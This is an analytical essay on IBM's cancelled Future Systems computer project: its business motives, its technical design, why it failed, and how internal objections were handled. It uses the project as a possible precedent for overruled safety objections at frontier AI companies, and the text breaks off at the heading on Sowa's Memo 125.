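# IBM's Future Systems project as a precedent for overruled safety objections at AI developers

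## IBM's situation in 1971 and the terms of the comparison

In 1971 IBM, then the leading maker of large computers, started a project called Future Systems (FS) to replace its main line of computers, System/370, with machines of a new and incompatible design. IBM cancelled the project in February 1975 and never built a machine to its specification. In the usual telling, engineers pointed out from the start that the design could not work, and managers ignored them.

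The usual account makes FS look like a precedent for more recent safety disputes inside frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both had such disputes. Whether the IBM case is any guide to them depends on whether that account is true and on how closely a warning that a computer will not work resembles a warning that an AI system may hurt people.

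### Why IBM wanted a new kind of machine

IBM announced System/370 in June 1970, during a recession. The new machines could run customers' existing programs for System/360, IBM's very successful line of 1964, but orders fell short of the company's expectations. Smotherman writes in *IBM Future System (FS)* that IBM's mainframe revenue stopped growing in these years. Richard Case, the engineer who later ran FS, described a further worry in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Richard Case* (2006). IBM had found that customers had a record surplus of installed computing power, which gave them little reason to order bigger computers.

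Jerrier Haddad of IBM had just reviewed the future of silicon technology and concluded, as Case put it, that the cost of circuits and memory "was going to zero faster than it could be measured." IBM's Corporate Technical Committee expected memory to become about 30 times cheaper in five years and another 30 times cheaper in the five years after that. It expected disk storage to become about ten times cheaper over the decade.

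Falling prices were a problem for IBM because revenue from memory is the price per bit times the number of bits sold. If the price fell to a thirtieth, IBM would have to sell 30 times as many bits to keep the same revenue. After ten years, with a second fall of the same size, it would have to sell 30 × 30 = 900 times as many. IBM was also used to growing by about 15 percent a year, which over ten years multiplies revenue by 1.15^10, or roughly 4. To maintain that growth, by 1980 it would need to sell about 3,600 times as much memory and 40 times as much disk space, to customers who were not using what they already had.

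Case and colleagues checked whether an ordinary successor to the System/370, a "System/380", would be enough for IBM. They did the calculation almost literally on the back of an envelope, using assumptions that favored the 380. They assumed that circuitry and storage per machine would grow as much from the 370 to the 380 as they had from the 360 to the 370. They also assumed that customers would adopt the 380 as eagerly as IBM had once hoped they would adopt the 370, which nobody believed, and that IBM could double its markup from cost to price, which nobody thought competitors would allow. Projected revenue still fell. Case said IBM had not had a year of falling revenue that anybody could remember, probably since about 1920.

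The way out was to make customers want far more computing, but programming held them back. Programmers were getting more expensive while machines got cheaper, and each new use for a computer had to wait for someone to write the program. Case gave the target as a fivefold rise in the productivity of a customer's programming staff. John Opel, then an IBM vice-president, led a task force on the question in the summer of 1971 (Smotherman dates it to August, other histories to May and June). Its members set a higher target, a tenfold cut in the cost of developing, running and maintaining application software. They settled on a design in which programs would treat all stored data alike.

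The premise was not eccentric. In the MIT paper *Recent Technical Advances in the Computer Industry and Their Future Impact*, Madnick (1973) also expected breakthroughs in hardware cost within five to ten years, and argued that computers would have to be structured and used differently for anyone to benefit.

Unusually, the demand for FS came from the top. Case called it "a top down requirement" and said that senior people were pressing to find out how to meet it. FS did not begin, he said, with engineers who knew how to do something and wanted support for it. His team was fairly confident that it could build machines that used a great deal of circuitry and memory, but much less confident about the fivefold gain in programming, on which the business case rested.

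John Sowa, who worked on the early designs, complicates this a little. According to Sowa (2016), in *Advanced Future Systems*, Bob Evans, the president of the division that developed IBM's large machines, asked in 1969 for a study of what cheap hardware might make possible. By June 1970, about half a dozen people had a design detailed enough to fill a full day of presentations. So engineers had ideas, and some were keen on them, well before Opel's task force met, but they were answering an executive's question and their design was still on paper. Case's description seems right in substance, and it affects how executives would have received objections, because an engineer who doubted FS was telling senior executives that they could not have a system they had decided the company needed.

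Some histories add a defensive motive for FS. In 1969 the US government sued IBM over monopoly practices, and IBM began to charge separately for software it had previously included in the price of its machines. In 1970 Gene Amdahl, one of IBM's best designers, left to build compatible computers that would run IBM's software. A machine with much more built into it would have been harder for rivals to copy, and one written objective of FS was a sound technical basis for selling hardware, software and services together again. When an interviewer asked Case whether the lawsuit or the separate pricing had influenced the decision to start FS, he replied, "Not that I know of." He later testified in that lawsuit and worked with IBM's outside lawyers, so he was not a neutral source on this point. Most likely, the motive existed but did not figure in the calculations he took part in.

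Smotherman writes that by the autumn of 1974, memory and disk prices had fallen less than IBM had predicted and System/370 was selling well. Case also remembered that orders had returned to the original target and that customers' machines were full, although nobody could detect any gain in programmer productivity. His interviewer, Burton Grad, had worked at IBM in the same years and remembered flat hardware sales for most of the decade, so the recovery may have been less clear than Case described. Still, the fear that had started the project was gone. FS could therefore fail because IBM was unable to build the machine or because IBM turned out not to need it, and the lack of need would not show that an engineer who had warned the machine couldn't be built was right.

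### The size of the bet, then and now

A bet-the-company programme is a project so large that its failure would endanger the firm or its leading position. FS was a greater risk to IBM's leading position than to its survival. In December 1970 the Corporate Technical Committee called the new architecture "a task equal to, if not larger than, our change to System /360". According to Smotherman, the project is reputed to have cost more than $1 billion by the time IBM cancelled it, a loss the company survived.

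IBM risked its market position on FS, which was meant to make all existing computers obsolete, including IBM's own. Case recalled that during the project a few people thought about an ordinary successor to System/370, but "nothing really got much done on it." For the first third or half of the project, his team believed it could turn the FS hardware into System/380s if necessary, but a decision about where in the design to place compatibility then removed that option. In 1975 Amdahl's new company delivered an IBM-compatible machine that Sowa judges far superior to anything IBM could offer before 1978. Sowa's verdict on the lost years may be harsh, because he thinks IBM passed over a better design from his own group, but FS did expose IBM to the risk of such a gap.

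The sums at frontier AI developers are much larger, even allowing for fifty years of inflation. OpenAI expected to spend about $856 billion on computing power and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, according to a July 2026 presentation that the Financial Times obtained and Stan (2026) summarised in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. It expected revenue of roughly $36 billion in 2026. The spending figure is a plan, and partners are to finance much of it. OpenAI's cash burn shows the strain on its own money more clearly, and *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (The Information, 2026) put it at $45 billion for 2026.

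Anthropic's figure is firmer because it comes from the securities filing for the company's stock-market listing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the amendment of 10 November 2026 lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that rate, annual revenue would be $68 billion, slightly less than the payments due that year, so the company needs to keep growing.

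Like IBM in 1971, Anthropic is betting on a forecast of how much computing customers will want. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring. It could lose customers to competitors if it orders too little, or may be unable to pay if it orders too much. Amodei said the company therefore plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile.

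The financial risks differ, though. IBM could stop FS and lose only what it had already spent. Some of Anthropic's contracts may require payment even for capacity it doesn't use. Kahn (2026) stressed in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time. An employee who asks to delay a model by six months on safety grounds is asking the company to forgo income while it keeps paying its bills. Objectors at these companies, like those at IBM, are therefore challenging something their employer believes it cannot give up, though this isn't evidence that money decided any particular dispute.

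### Two kinds of objection and three ways to reject one

A feasibility objection is a warning that a project will not work, or will be late or over budget. A safety objection is a warning that a project may harm people, including people outside the company, even if it works as a product. Suppose an engineer at a company that makes train brakes writes to her managers. Her objection is about feasibility if she writes that the new brake will not be ready by spring, and about safety if she writes that it may fail on wet rails and injure passengers. If she writes that the schedule leaves no time for wet-rail tests, her objection is about both feasibility and safety.

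Managers have a selfish reason to listen to a warning that the brake will be late, since a late brake costs the firm money, while a failed one hurts passengers. It is also easy to tell whether that warning was right, because everybody can see whether the brake is ready by the deadline. A safety warning is harder to judge. Suppose the engineer correctly puts the chance of a serious accident at 5 percent a year. The chance of ten years without an accident is then 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, and after ten such years most of her colleagues would probably conclude that she had worried over nothing.

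People often say that a company "ignored" a warning when it went ahead despite an objection. That word can describe at least three different events, which the rest of the comparison treats separately.

| Term | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Overruled | Managers heard the objection, answered it with reasons and decided against it | The chief engineer replies that the brake held in forty wet-rail tests, and approves it |
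| Ignored | Managers received the objection but never answered it on its merits | The chief engineer thanks her for the memo and never mentions wet rails again |
| Suppressed | Someone prevented the objection from being voiced, or punished the person who voiced it | Her manager orders her to withdraw the memo, or demotes her for sending it |

Overruling an objection is an ordinary part of running a company, and the managers who do it are sometimes right. Under these definitions, managers who reply only "we have decided to go ahead" have ignored the objection rather than overruled it, because they gave no reasons. An objection can be both ignored and suppressed, for example if managers leave a first memo unanswered and punish the author of a second. Suppression is the hardest to prove, because an employer who demotes or dismisses an objector will usually give another reason.

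The same five questions apply to every case that follows, at IBM and at the AI developers:

1. What did the objector say, and when? A memo from the time is better evidence than a recollection. Case gave his interview 31 years after the cancellation, and people who remember a failed project tend to remember having doubted it. The date also matters because a warning costs a company less to heed before it has committed its money and staff.

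2. Who heard it? If a warning stopped two levels below the person who made the decision, that person did not reject it. The fault then lies with whoever failed to pass it on, or with the lack of any route for it.

3. What answer came back? This separates an objection that managers overruled from one that they ignored, and often it is the worst documented part of a dispute, because people keep their own memos more carefully than the replies.

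4. What happened to the objector? Promotion, a sideways move, resignation and dismissal are all possible. Where the company and the objector disagree about the reason, both accounts belong in the record.

5. What did later events show? The objector may have been right, wrong, or right for a reason other than the one given. With safety objections there may be no verdict yet, and as the brake example shows, a stretch of years without harm may be weak evidence that the warning was mistaken.

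## The Future Systems design and why it failed

Future Systems combined a single-level store with direct execution of high-level languages. In a single-level store, programs address all data the same way, whether it is in memory or on disk. In direct execution, the hardware's instructions correspond to statements in programming languages such as IBM's PL/I, so programs need little or no compiling. IBM's internal papers and later products support only part of the usual explanation for the project's failure, which is that nobody could have built both features into one machine in one step.

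### One task done two ways

Suppose a chain of shops keeps 1,000 sales figures from its northern branches in one file on disk and 1,000 from its southern branches in another. It wants a third file with the 1,000 sums. Programmers call such an ordered list of values an array. On a System/370 the job, slightly simplified, goes like this:

1. The program opens the two files and reserves space in memory for the figures.
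2. It copies the figures from disk into that space.
3. It adds them one pair at a time. The processor fetches a northern figure from one numbered location in memory, adds the southern figure from another, stores the sum in a third, moves to the next position and checks whether any figures remain. At five instructions a pair, that makes 5,000 instructions.
4. The program writes the sums to the third file and closes all three.

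The programmer writes all of this in a language such as COBOL or PL/I, and a compiler translates it into machine instructions once, before the program runs. In memory the figures are only strings of bits, so if one file holds decimal numbers and the other binary ones, and nobody has noticed, the processor may add them and produce nonsense.

The fullest description of the alternative comes from McPherson (1970), in *Higher Level System*, the final report of an IBM study group that met before FS began. McPherson's group wanted every piece of data to have a descriptor, a record of its type, size, structure and current location. The programmer would write only TOTAL = NORTH + SOUTH, and the machine would execute that statement itself:

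1. It looks up the descriptors of NORTH and SOUTH and compares them. If one array is decimal and the other binary, it converts one of them. If one has 1,000 figures and the other 900, it stops with an error message in the programmer's own terms.
2. It adds all the pairs and keeps the result under a temporary name. If some figures are still on disk, the single-level store fetches them without any instruction from the program.
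3. It checks for a hardware error. NORTH and SOUTH are still intact, so it can simply try again.
4. It creates a descriptor for TOTAL and attaches the result. The program has no file to write or close, because TOTAL already belongs to the permanent store.

Microcode, the low-level code inside a processor that carries out its more complex instructions, would do much of this work. But the machine may have to repeat the checks every time the statement runs, whereas a compiler does such work once. If checking the descriptors took as long as 20 additions (an invented figure), adding 1,000 pairs would take as long as 1,020 additions, or 2 percent longer, while adding a single pair would take as long as 21. McPherson's group knew about this slowdown for single values and hoped that extra hardware or better microcode would remove it.

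The group also had an economic reason to tolerate some waste. A typical customer split its spending about equally among renting the system, programming it and operating it, and the processor accounted for less than 7 percent of the total. A 25 percent cut in programming costs would save about 8 percent of the total, so the customer would spend less overall even if the processor cost twice as much.

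The group already had a measurement of how fast direct execution ran. At IBM's Palo Alto centre, researchers had put APL, a language built around arrays, directly into the microcode of a small System/360 computer, the Model 25. It ran APL about as fast as the much more expensive Model 50, on which ordinary software interpreted each statement. But on array work it reached only half the speed of compiled FORTRAN, excluding compile time. Even after improvements, the researchers expected 40 to 50 percent of the speed of compiled code. Array work was also where descriptors added the least overhead, whereas commercial customers mostly ran compiled COBOL programs, which handle one field of one record after another.

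In February 1970 the group unanimously called the new system "both feasible and necessary". In its final report in May, the group was more cautious. It wrote that there was as yet "no proof of feasibility" and asked for an exploratory programme of several years, with prototypes, which "might also fail". It also warned that the design was so tightly connected that a failure in one part could ruin the value of the rest. IBM's existing product line was meant to give the company time for this programme. Instead, IBM made FS the replacement for that line in 1971.

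### Radin's layers and the FS Machine

The architecture IBM chose in 1971 came from George Radin, whom Case called the project's "intellectual giant" at the level of detail. Radin proposed three layers, which four models of increasing power would implement. Every object, such as a program or a set of records, would have a unique six-byte name, a length that allows about 281 trillion names. Programs would refer to objects by name, without access to their storage locations.

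Programmers would write for the top interface, the ADI, and a compiler would translate their programs to a lower interface, the EDI. Case told the Computer History Museum that one of the interfaces was close enough to a conventional machine's for his team to count on the System/380 as a fallback. A layered design like this needs only a translator between the layers, not hardware that executes high-level statements.

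Smotherman recounts that by mid-1972, engineers at Endicott, New York, and Böblingen, Germany, had objected to the layers. They argued that they should have to provide only the top interface, which would have left them free to design the inside of their machines. The two sides compromised on a design they called the FS Machine (FSM), in which engineers could build the EDI directly into their machines and a compiler would still supply the ADI. The architects regarded the dispute as a "power play" by engineers who wanted more responsibility. The compromise was probably the compatibility decision that removed the System/380 fallback.

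If so, engineers were at least partly responsible for the part of FS that later looked least feasible, and they added it against the architects' wishes. Some engineers had started similar work before FS began. In 1970 a group at Endicott designed hardware for APL, and two designers at IBM's Boulder laboratory worked on hardware for PL/I's data structures.

The FSM did not last as long as the project. Sowa (1974), in *Analysis of Selected Aspects of GRAD*, the memo on FS that circulated widely inside IBM, gave three reasons. The FSM was too complex to build efficiently in hardware, it was still not general enough to handle every language's data types, and it stopped optimising compilers, which look for the fastest way to carry out a program, from making their own choices. The FSM's performance fell short of what the project required, and IBM scrapped its set of computational instructions some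 time before November 1974.

By the end, FS no longer fully combined the two ideas. It kept the single-level store and a large set of "system operations", which did work that an operating system normally does. One planned instruction did the job of a linkage editor, the program that joins separately compiled pieces of software. IBM meant to write these operations in microcode separately for each of the three machines then planned. Sowa thought it wiser to write them once in ordinary instructions, get them working, and then move only the busiest fifth or so into microcode.

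The FSM also left the software without common conventions on basics such as how to describe data. The designers of the operating system, code-named Colby, had not drawn up their own because the FSM had looked like a complete set. According to Sowa, few people understood the FSM well enough to notice what it lacked. As a result, the teams working on different parts of Colby made assumptions that often conflicted.

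### How fast the machines would have been

The largest FS machine was code-named Vanderbilt. In 1973 Sowa attended a presentation of its hardware, which filled sixteen circuit boards. The presenter said that each board held as much circuitry as an entire System/370 Model 168, one of IBM's largest computers at the time. Vanderbilt was expected to run about three times as fast as one Model 168, so it would have done about a fifth as much work per unit of circuitry.

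Sowa recorded those numbers from memory, in a note he added to the memo long afterwards. The memo itself is less favourable to Vanderbilt, putting its processing power no higher than that of the Model 195 or two linked Model 168s, which the largest customers already had. On that estimate, each circuit would have done about an eighth of the work.

Sowa asked the presenter why IBM did not just build sixteen Model 168s. The question is a little unfair, because sixteen computers do not run one program sixteen times as fast. Sowa's own memo notes that IMS, IBM's main database product, ran no faster on two processors than on one. The designers had also intended to use cheap circuits freely to make programming easier, but this would have given no extra speed to a customer who already needed it.

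The comparison with System/370 programs was more damaging. Vanderbilt could run them through an emulator, microcode that made the machine behave like a System/370. In the later note, Sowa wrote that the emulator ran "many times faster" than FS's own instructions on the same machine, and called this the major reason for the cancellation. Sowa gave no exact ratio, and the comparison probably rested on simulations, since IBM never finished an FS machine. Both modes used the same circuits, so the difference must have come from the FS instructions and the microcode behind them.

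The hardware was also inefficient, even without the FS software. IBM later removed the FS microcode from the Vanderbilt design, kept the System/370 emulator and sold the machine from 1980 as the IBM 3081. Sowa judged that it needed significantly more circuitry for its speed than IBM's other computers of the time, and that IBM had to cut the price to compete.

Watts Humphrey, who ran the Endicott laboratory during part of the project, recalled another estimate in *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 14*. He told Booch that COBOL programs would have run slower on FS, planned for the late 1970s, than on the System/360, announced in 1964, "by quite a bit". Humphrey was speaking decades later, had not worked on FS himself and gave no number, but the estimate fits what the Palo Alto experiment had shown about compiled code in 1970.

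### Why customers would have stayed away

Sowa expected Vanderbilt to reach customers in 1980 with a speed of about 4 MIPS (million instructions per second). He thought IBM could build a proven design such as the Model 168 in faster, cheaper circuits and offer a compatible machine of about 8 MIPS by 1977. He argued that nobody who had bought that machine would move three years later to an incompatible one half as fast. But if IBM did not build the 8 MIPS machine, large customers would have nothing to buy from IBM for years, and competitors would supply them.

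IBM tested this soon after it cancelled FS. Its engineers transferred the Model 168 design to the circuits intended for Vanderbilt and produced the IBM 3033, which IBM announced in 1977 and delivered in 1978. Development took 28 months up to the first shipment, compared with 40 for the Model 168. Sowa was therefore right about the method and nearly right about the date, though the 8 MIPS figure remained an estimate.

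Because the new machine was incompatible, customers would also have had to convert their COBOL and assembly-language programs, which in many cases would probably have cost more than the computer itself. McPherson's group did have a plan for migration. IBM's *HLS Interim Report* (1970) proposed that the new machine emulate the System/360, accept its data, and if possible switch between emulation and direct execution within one job. Sowa was therefore too harsh when he later wrote in *Advanced Future Systems* that the most serious weakness of McPherson's report was its failure to deal with migration.

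The plan depended on the new mode being better than the old one. But the emulator turned out to be many times faster, so customers who paid to convert their programs would have made them slower. New functions might have made up for that, but by late 1974 an IBM committee had concluded that nothing in the first two groups of Colby features would persuade anyone to migrate. Sowa thought the third group would come too late.

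The single-level store also had a practical problem. If an FS machine broke down, all its data would be out of reach until someone repaired it, whereas the operators of a broken System/370 could carry a disk pack or tape to another computer. FS was to keep two copies of everything, but in the same room, so one fire could have destroyed both. Some customers would therefore have wanted to copy the whole store elsewhere frequently, but the planned equipment could not move data fast enough. Sowa complained that nobody had worked out the consequences of the single-level store, though he did not conclude that the idea was bad. He also complained that none of the compilers, editors or other components planned for Colby used the store to do anything that a System/370 could not do in much the same way.

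IBM's planners estimated how long it would take to integrate the software from their experience with an earlier operating system, in proportion to the number of lines of code. Sowa objected that possible interactions increase as the factorial of the number of components, which would mean more than 3.6 million for ten components. That exaggerates the difficulty if mainly pairs of components interfere, since ten components form only 45 pairs. But twenty components form 190 pairs, so doubling the size of a system roughly quadruples the number of pairs. An estimate proportional to size would still have been far too low.

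### System/38 and the claim that FS was impossible

Before IBM committed to FS, Bob Evans had asked Humphrey to lead a small group to assess whether the hardware architecture was feasible. Humphrey reported that there was no technical reason IBM could not build such a family of systems. He was less sure that IBM should build it, but Evans had not asked him that. IBM's later history supports his answer on feasibility, but only for one small machine.

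IBM announced the System/38, a computer for medium-sized businesses, in October 1978 and delivered it in July 1980. According to *The IBM System/38*, a textbook chapter on its architecture, programs had a single 64-bit address space in which files on disk and data in memory looked the same. A hidden bit attached to each word let the hardware distinguish protected pointers, which grant access to objects, from ordinary data. IBM (1980) advertised "a unique high-level machine architecture". One add instruction, for example, worked on every type of number, because a table in the program described each operand.

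When a programmer created a program, however, the system translated those high-level instructions into lower-level code that resembled ordinary System/370 instructions, and the processor ran only that code. The translation did in advance, and only once, much of the work that the FSM would have done during every run. The design kept the single-level store and the high-level interface but gave up direct execution. It also came close to Radin's original arrangement, in which a compiler stood between the layers.

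System/38's design also had drawbacks. Its operating system and related programs took about 900,000 lines of code, plus another 400,000 lines of microcode, and the machine had too little processing power for its load. The backup problem also returned. Because programs no longer distinguished memory from disk, a programmer could not make the machine save a record to disk immediately, which matters when the record is a payment. The designers added a setting for each object that determined how often the system saved it.

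Accounts differ on how much System/38 owed to FS. Case thought that its designers at IBM's laboratory in Rochester, Minnesota, knew about FS but arrived at similar ideas on their own. He remembered their project starting after FS had ended, and said that for political reasons they would not have wanted to admit to "picking up the failures". Emerson Pugh and his co-authors, whose history of IBM's computers Smotherman cites, write that the Rochester group met the FS architects several times and "embraced many of the FS design concepts". Sowa calls System/38 a scaled-down version of FS.

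The dates count against Case. Glenn Henry, who started the System/38 architecture, writes on the website of Glenn's Computer Museum that the project took seven years. The first delivery was in 1980, so work would have started in 1973, well before the cancellation. The designs are also similar in how they identify objects. Radin wanted a unique six-byte name for each object, and System/38 identified each object by the upper six bytes of its address. But Henry's short account does not mention FS, and Rochester had its own expertise. Frank Soltis, one of the main designers there, had written a doctoral dissertation on the automatic allocation of computer storage in 1968. The Rochester group most likely borrowed ideas from FS without inheriting the project. The origin of the ideas makes little difference to the question of feasibility, because the machine worked.

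### John Cocke's alternative

A bolder claim is that IBM could have had a working FS in the early 1970s, on large machines as well as small ones. It rests on the ideas of John Cocke, an IBM computer designer who advised Sowa's group. Cocke held that designers should put nothing into hardware that a good compiler could handle as fast or faster, so he favoured a processor with a few simple instructions, an approach later known as RISC (reduced instruction set computing).

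The programmer still writes one line, and the compiler reads the descriptors of the arrays NORTH and SOUTH before the program runs. If it finds two lists of 1,000 decimal numbers, it produces a short loop of simple instructions without further checks. The machine needs to read descriptors during the run only where the compiler could not resolve them in advance.

Sowa (2016) argues in *Computer Systems* that by 1971 Cocke had persuaded the group that a conventional computer with descriptors and a well-designed compiler could run the FS software. The computer might be a modified System/370, Cocke's own machine or both, and its hardware would need only protection bits to mark where pointers were stored. On this view, programming for FS could have begun in 1971, and the first large FS machine could have been an option on the 3033.

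The best evidence for this came two decades later. In 1994 IBM announced that the AS/400, the successor to System/38, would move to the hardware of its Power computers, which descended from Cocke's design. According to Sowa, the only addition that hardware needed was one extra bit for every 64-bit word. IBM sold the AS/400 in very large numbers, and Case considered it a greater economic success than competing machines from Digital Equipment and Data General. A simple processor can therefore support a single-level store and a high-level interface at commercial speed.

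That does not prove that IBM could have done it in 1971. Processors and compilers improved enormously between then and 1994, and by 1994 the software already existed. Sowa was also defending his own work. The covering memorandum of IBM's *AFS System Architecture Manual* (1971) names him as one of the two main originators of the ideas behind his group's design, Advanced Future System (AFS). IBM's *AFS Fundamental Concepts and System Language* (1971) presented that design, which had its own high-level machine language, as an alternative to a compatible extension of System/370. And in his 1974 memo Sowa advised against putting FS's 16-byte pointers into an interim System/370 model, because the step was "too drastic". The advice concerned a product that IBM needed quickly, so he did not contradict himself outright, but it suggests that the change looked harder then than it did in retrospect.

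### What was infeasible

By 1980 the single-level store had proved feasible, at least on a small business computer. Nobody had shown that it would work for an airline with thousands of terminals, the kind of customer FS was supposed to serve from the start. McPherson's group had thought a small machine would be a good place to start, because designers could correct mistakes quickly and a partial version would probably find buyers, but IBM put most of its effort into larger machines.

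Direct execution of high-level languages was possible too, as the Palo Alto experiment had shown, but it could not compete with compiled code. Relying on it was the real technical error in FS, which IBM had partly corrected by dropping the FSM's computational instructions. The hardware plan could produce a working machine, which IBM sold as the 3081, but not one that ran FS programs fast enough for large customers to want it.

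Case knew from the first day that the schedule he had set was impossible. No date was both late enough for the engineers to accept and early enough for the sales force and executives, so he chose one in between to get the project started. Three years later, in 1974, the predicted announcement was no closer. System/38, which had much narrower aims, took seven years.

The organisation could not have delivered the system either, even with more time. Teams at many sites were writing components before anyone had settled the conventions those components had to share. To keep the design secret, IBM had split the hardware description into 15 separately controlled documents, so a programmer with permission to read about addresses needed further permission to read about instructions. Case believed that a project with so many people had to be spread over many places. Sowa wanted about ten designers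 in one place to finish the basic architecture first, while everyone else worked on products for the existing line. He wrote that the operating system "could never be built with the current organization and implementation plan", but he did not rule out building it another way.

An engineer in 1971 would therefore have been wrong to warn that no one could build a computer of this kind, but right to warn that IBM could not deliver this version by the promised date and at a speed its largest customers would accept.

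## Who objected inside IBM and what became of their objections

It is hard to establish whether any engineer gave IBM that warning in 1971. Accounts of ignored engineers generally give no names or dates and cite no documents. The surviving papers from 1970 and 1971 are by people who wanted to build such a machine. Most of the evidence for early doubt comes from interviews and web pages produced decades later. The earliest known document attacking the whole plan is Sowa's memo of November 1974, three years into the project.

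The table separates papers of the time from later recollections.

| Date | What happened | Response | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February 1970 | McPherson's study group unanimously endorsed a higher-level system | Evans heard a presentation the next day | Paper of the time: McPherson |
| 1970 | Humphrey told Evans that IBM could build such machines | Evans went ahead | Recollection: Booch |
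| Late 1970 | Bill Worley, of Sowa's group, criticised Endicott's hardware for APL | Endicott looked for another design | Recollection: *Advanced Future Systems* |
| 1 March 1971 | Carl Conti, who managed Sowa's group, circulated its own design as feasible | Opel's task force later chose Radin's | Paper of the time: IBM |
| Summer 1971 | Cocke discussed the problems of complex hardware with Sowa's group | None known from senior managers | Recollection: *Computer Systems* |
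| Mid-1972 | Engineers at Endicott and Böblingen opposed Radin's layers | A compromise | Later history: Smotherman |
| Spring 1974 | Reviewers from IBM's Cambridge centre and MIT proposed building the software in small steps | Managers refused, citing schedules and organisation | Memo of about six months later: Sowa |
| Before the cancellation, no exact date | Case warned his superiors that FS was failing | They told him to continue | Recollection: Computer History Museum |
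| 27 November 1974 | Sowa wrote Memo 125, which circulated widely | No known reply | Paper of the time: Sowa |
| 14 February 1975 | IBM announced the end of FS | Case moved to the research division | Recollection: Computer History Museum |

### Enthusiasm in 1970 and 1971

McPherson's group was an unlikely place to find a sceptic. It met roughly every two weeks from November 1969 to February 1970 and invited every group it could identify inside IBM with ideas for a machine working at the level of programming languages. Several of the thirteen members had worked on such machines themselves. Sowa later complained in *Advanced Future Systems* that the group had not heard from the three designers most likely to argue for something simpler: Amdahl, Cocke and Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of System/360.

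The unanimous vote is weak evidence that nobody at IBM had doubts, because most of the group already liked the idea. It does show that the engineers IBM consulted first were in favour. The order of events may also have mattered. Evans heard the group's presentation the day after it voted, but McPherson did not date the final report, which warned that the programme might fail, until almost three months later.

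Humphrey, whose feasibility check took him to IBM's laboratory at Hursley in England, had doubts about building such machines. "Whether that was a good idea or not, he didn't ask me," he told Booch. Humphrey does not say that he raised his doubts anyway. If he did not, Evans had no objection from him to reject.

Sowa's own group was optimistic too. In its February 1971 architecture manual for AFS, its rival design, the group described a processor that would work through whole statements instead of single instructions. Conti wrote in the covering memo that he hoped close study of the group's reports would convince readers that "what we propose can actually be done". The group's simulated machine took 6.1 microseconds to multiply out 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 in a loop, against 9.5 on a System/360 Model 85. With a function that repeatedly called itself, the same calculation took 20.8 microseconds, against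 215.

The group warned that its model was too crude for readers to rely on the tenfold advantage, and the model left out the time needed to translate the programs. Still, six months before FS began, the group that later produced the project's best-known critic expected a high-level machine to be at least as fast as an ordinary one.

According to Sowa, Cocke changed the group's mind that summer. Sowa writes in *Computer Systems* that Cocke, as a consultant to AFS, discussed "all the issues in Memo 125" with its members. This account is plausible because it fits Cocke's views and the machines he later designed. But Sowa is describing conversations from 1971 by reference to a memo he wrote in 1974, and no known document from 1971 confirms them. He may have made Cocke's remarks sound more complete than they were at the time.

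It is also unclear whether Cocke's objections reached anyone who could act on them. Sowa writes that Conti presented a design for modified conventional hardware to Opel's task force in 1971, but was "too low in the corporate pecking order" to prevail. The task force considered several proposals before choosing Radin's, so it heard Conti's as a competing plan for the same kind of system rather than a warning that the system could not work. Nobody has produced its reasons for turning Conti down, so there is no way to tell whether it overruled or ignored him.

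Sowa's account also undermines the claim that FS was hopeless from the start. He writes that IBM could have carried out the task force's plan of September 1971 with minimal changes to any System/370. He thinks the trouble began when a reorganisation that month put in charge a man who insisted on building PL/I's data structures into the hardware.

IBM's engineers acted on one sound technical objection early in the project, but did not end up with a better machine. At the end of 1970 Worley wrote a memo showing that Endicott's proposed hardware suited APL and little else. It would have run COBOL inefficiently, and COBOL was the language that customers used most on the System/360 machines built in Endicott. Al Magdall, who managed advanced systems there, responded by inviting Ray Larner, one of the Boulder designers working on hardware for PL/I's data structures, to help with hardware that would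 suit other languages too. According to Sowa in *Advanced Future Systems*, the memo got rid of a poor design but gave Larner a great deal of influence over the next one.

### Objections while FS was under way

The best-recorded protest by engineers came from Endicott and Böblingen in 1972, against Radin's layers. The engineers did not argue that FS was impossible, and they largely got what they wanted.

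The architects' description of the protest as a "power play" comes from the history by Pugh and his co-authors, which Smotherman quotes. It may have been accurate about the engineers' motives, but engineers who want more responsibility can still be right about a design. Case seems to have been on the losing side. He told the Computer History Museum that he sometimes wondered whether things would have gone differently if he had been "more successful on the direct implementation debate". If he meant this dispute, as seems likely, the objection that failed in 1972 was the project director's.

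By 1973 doubts about FS were spreading, but people mostly expressed them in ways that required no answer. When Sowa asked why IBM did not simply build sixteen Model 168s, the presenter "just glared at me", he recalls in his later preface to the memo. People joked that Moses went into the desert and saw FS, a pun on a Hebrew word for "absolutely nothing". Sowa's colleague Bob Bacon drew a comic book about an employee who spends his time on task forces, the committees IBM kept setting up to solve the project's latest critical problem. Another colleague, Jack Gelb, arranged a transfer to Palo Alto in 1974 because, according to Sowa in *The Adventures of Task-Force Tim*, "he'd rather be in California" if FS collapsed. These people had evidently reached a judgement about FS, but their jokes and transfers did not put it to anyone who could stop the project.

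Marketing objected more forcefully. Humphrey, by then running the Endicott laboratory, said that he and others were asking questions about FS. He told Booch that when the estimates showed COBOL programs would run slower on FS than on a System/360, "nobody reacted to that, except Marketing blew up". Marketing took its complaint to higher management. The date of the complaint is uncertain because Humphrey placed FS in 1970 to 1972, but IBM did not cancel it until 1975.

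In the spring of 1974, IBM's Cambridge Scientific Center and consultants from MIT reviewed the whole project. They recommended that IBM build a basic working version of Colby, the operating system, and then add features one at a time. Managers rejected this because it did not fit the project's schedules and organisation. "If so, then the current plan is unrealistic," Sowa wrote that November. He predicted that Colby would develop in small steps anyway, and said the only question was whether most of them would come after IBM had "inflicted" the system on its customers.

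The managers gave a reason, so they overruled the reviewers rather than ignoring them. The reason was poor because it did not address whether the reviewers were right about how to build an operating system. The schedule was also not fixed, since it had already slipped several times and was based on dates that Case had never believed in. But the only known account of the exchange is a few sentences by someone who agreed with the reviewers, and he may have left out better arguments that the managers made.

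### Memo 125

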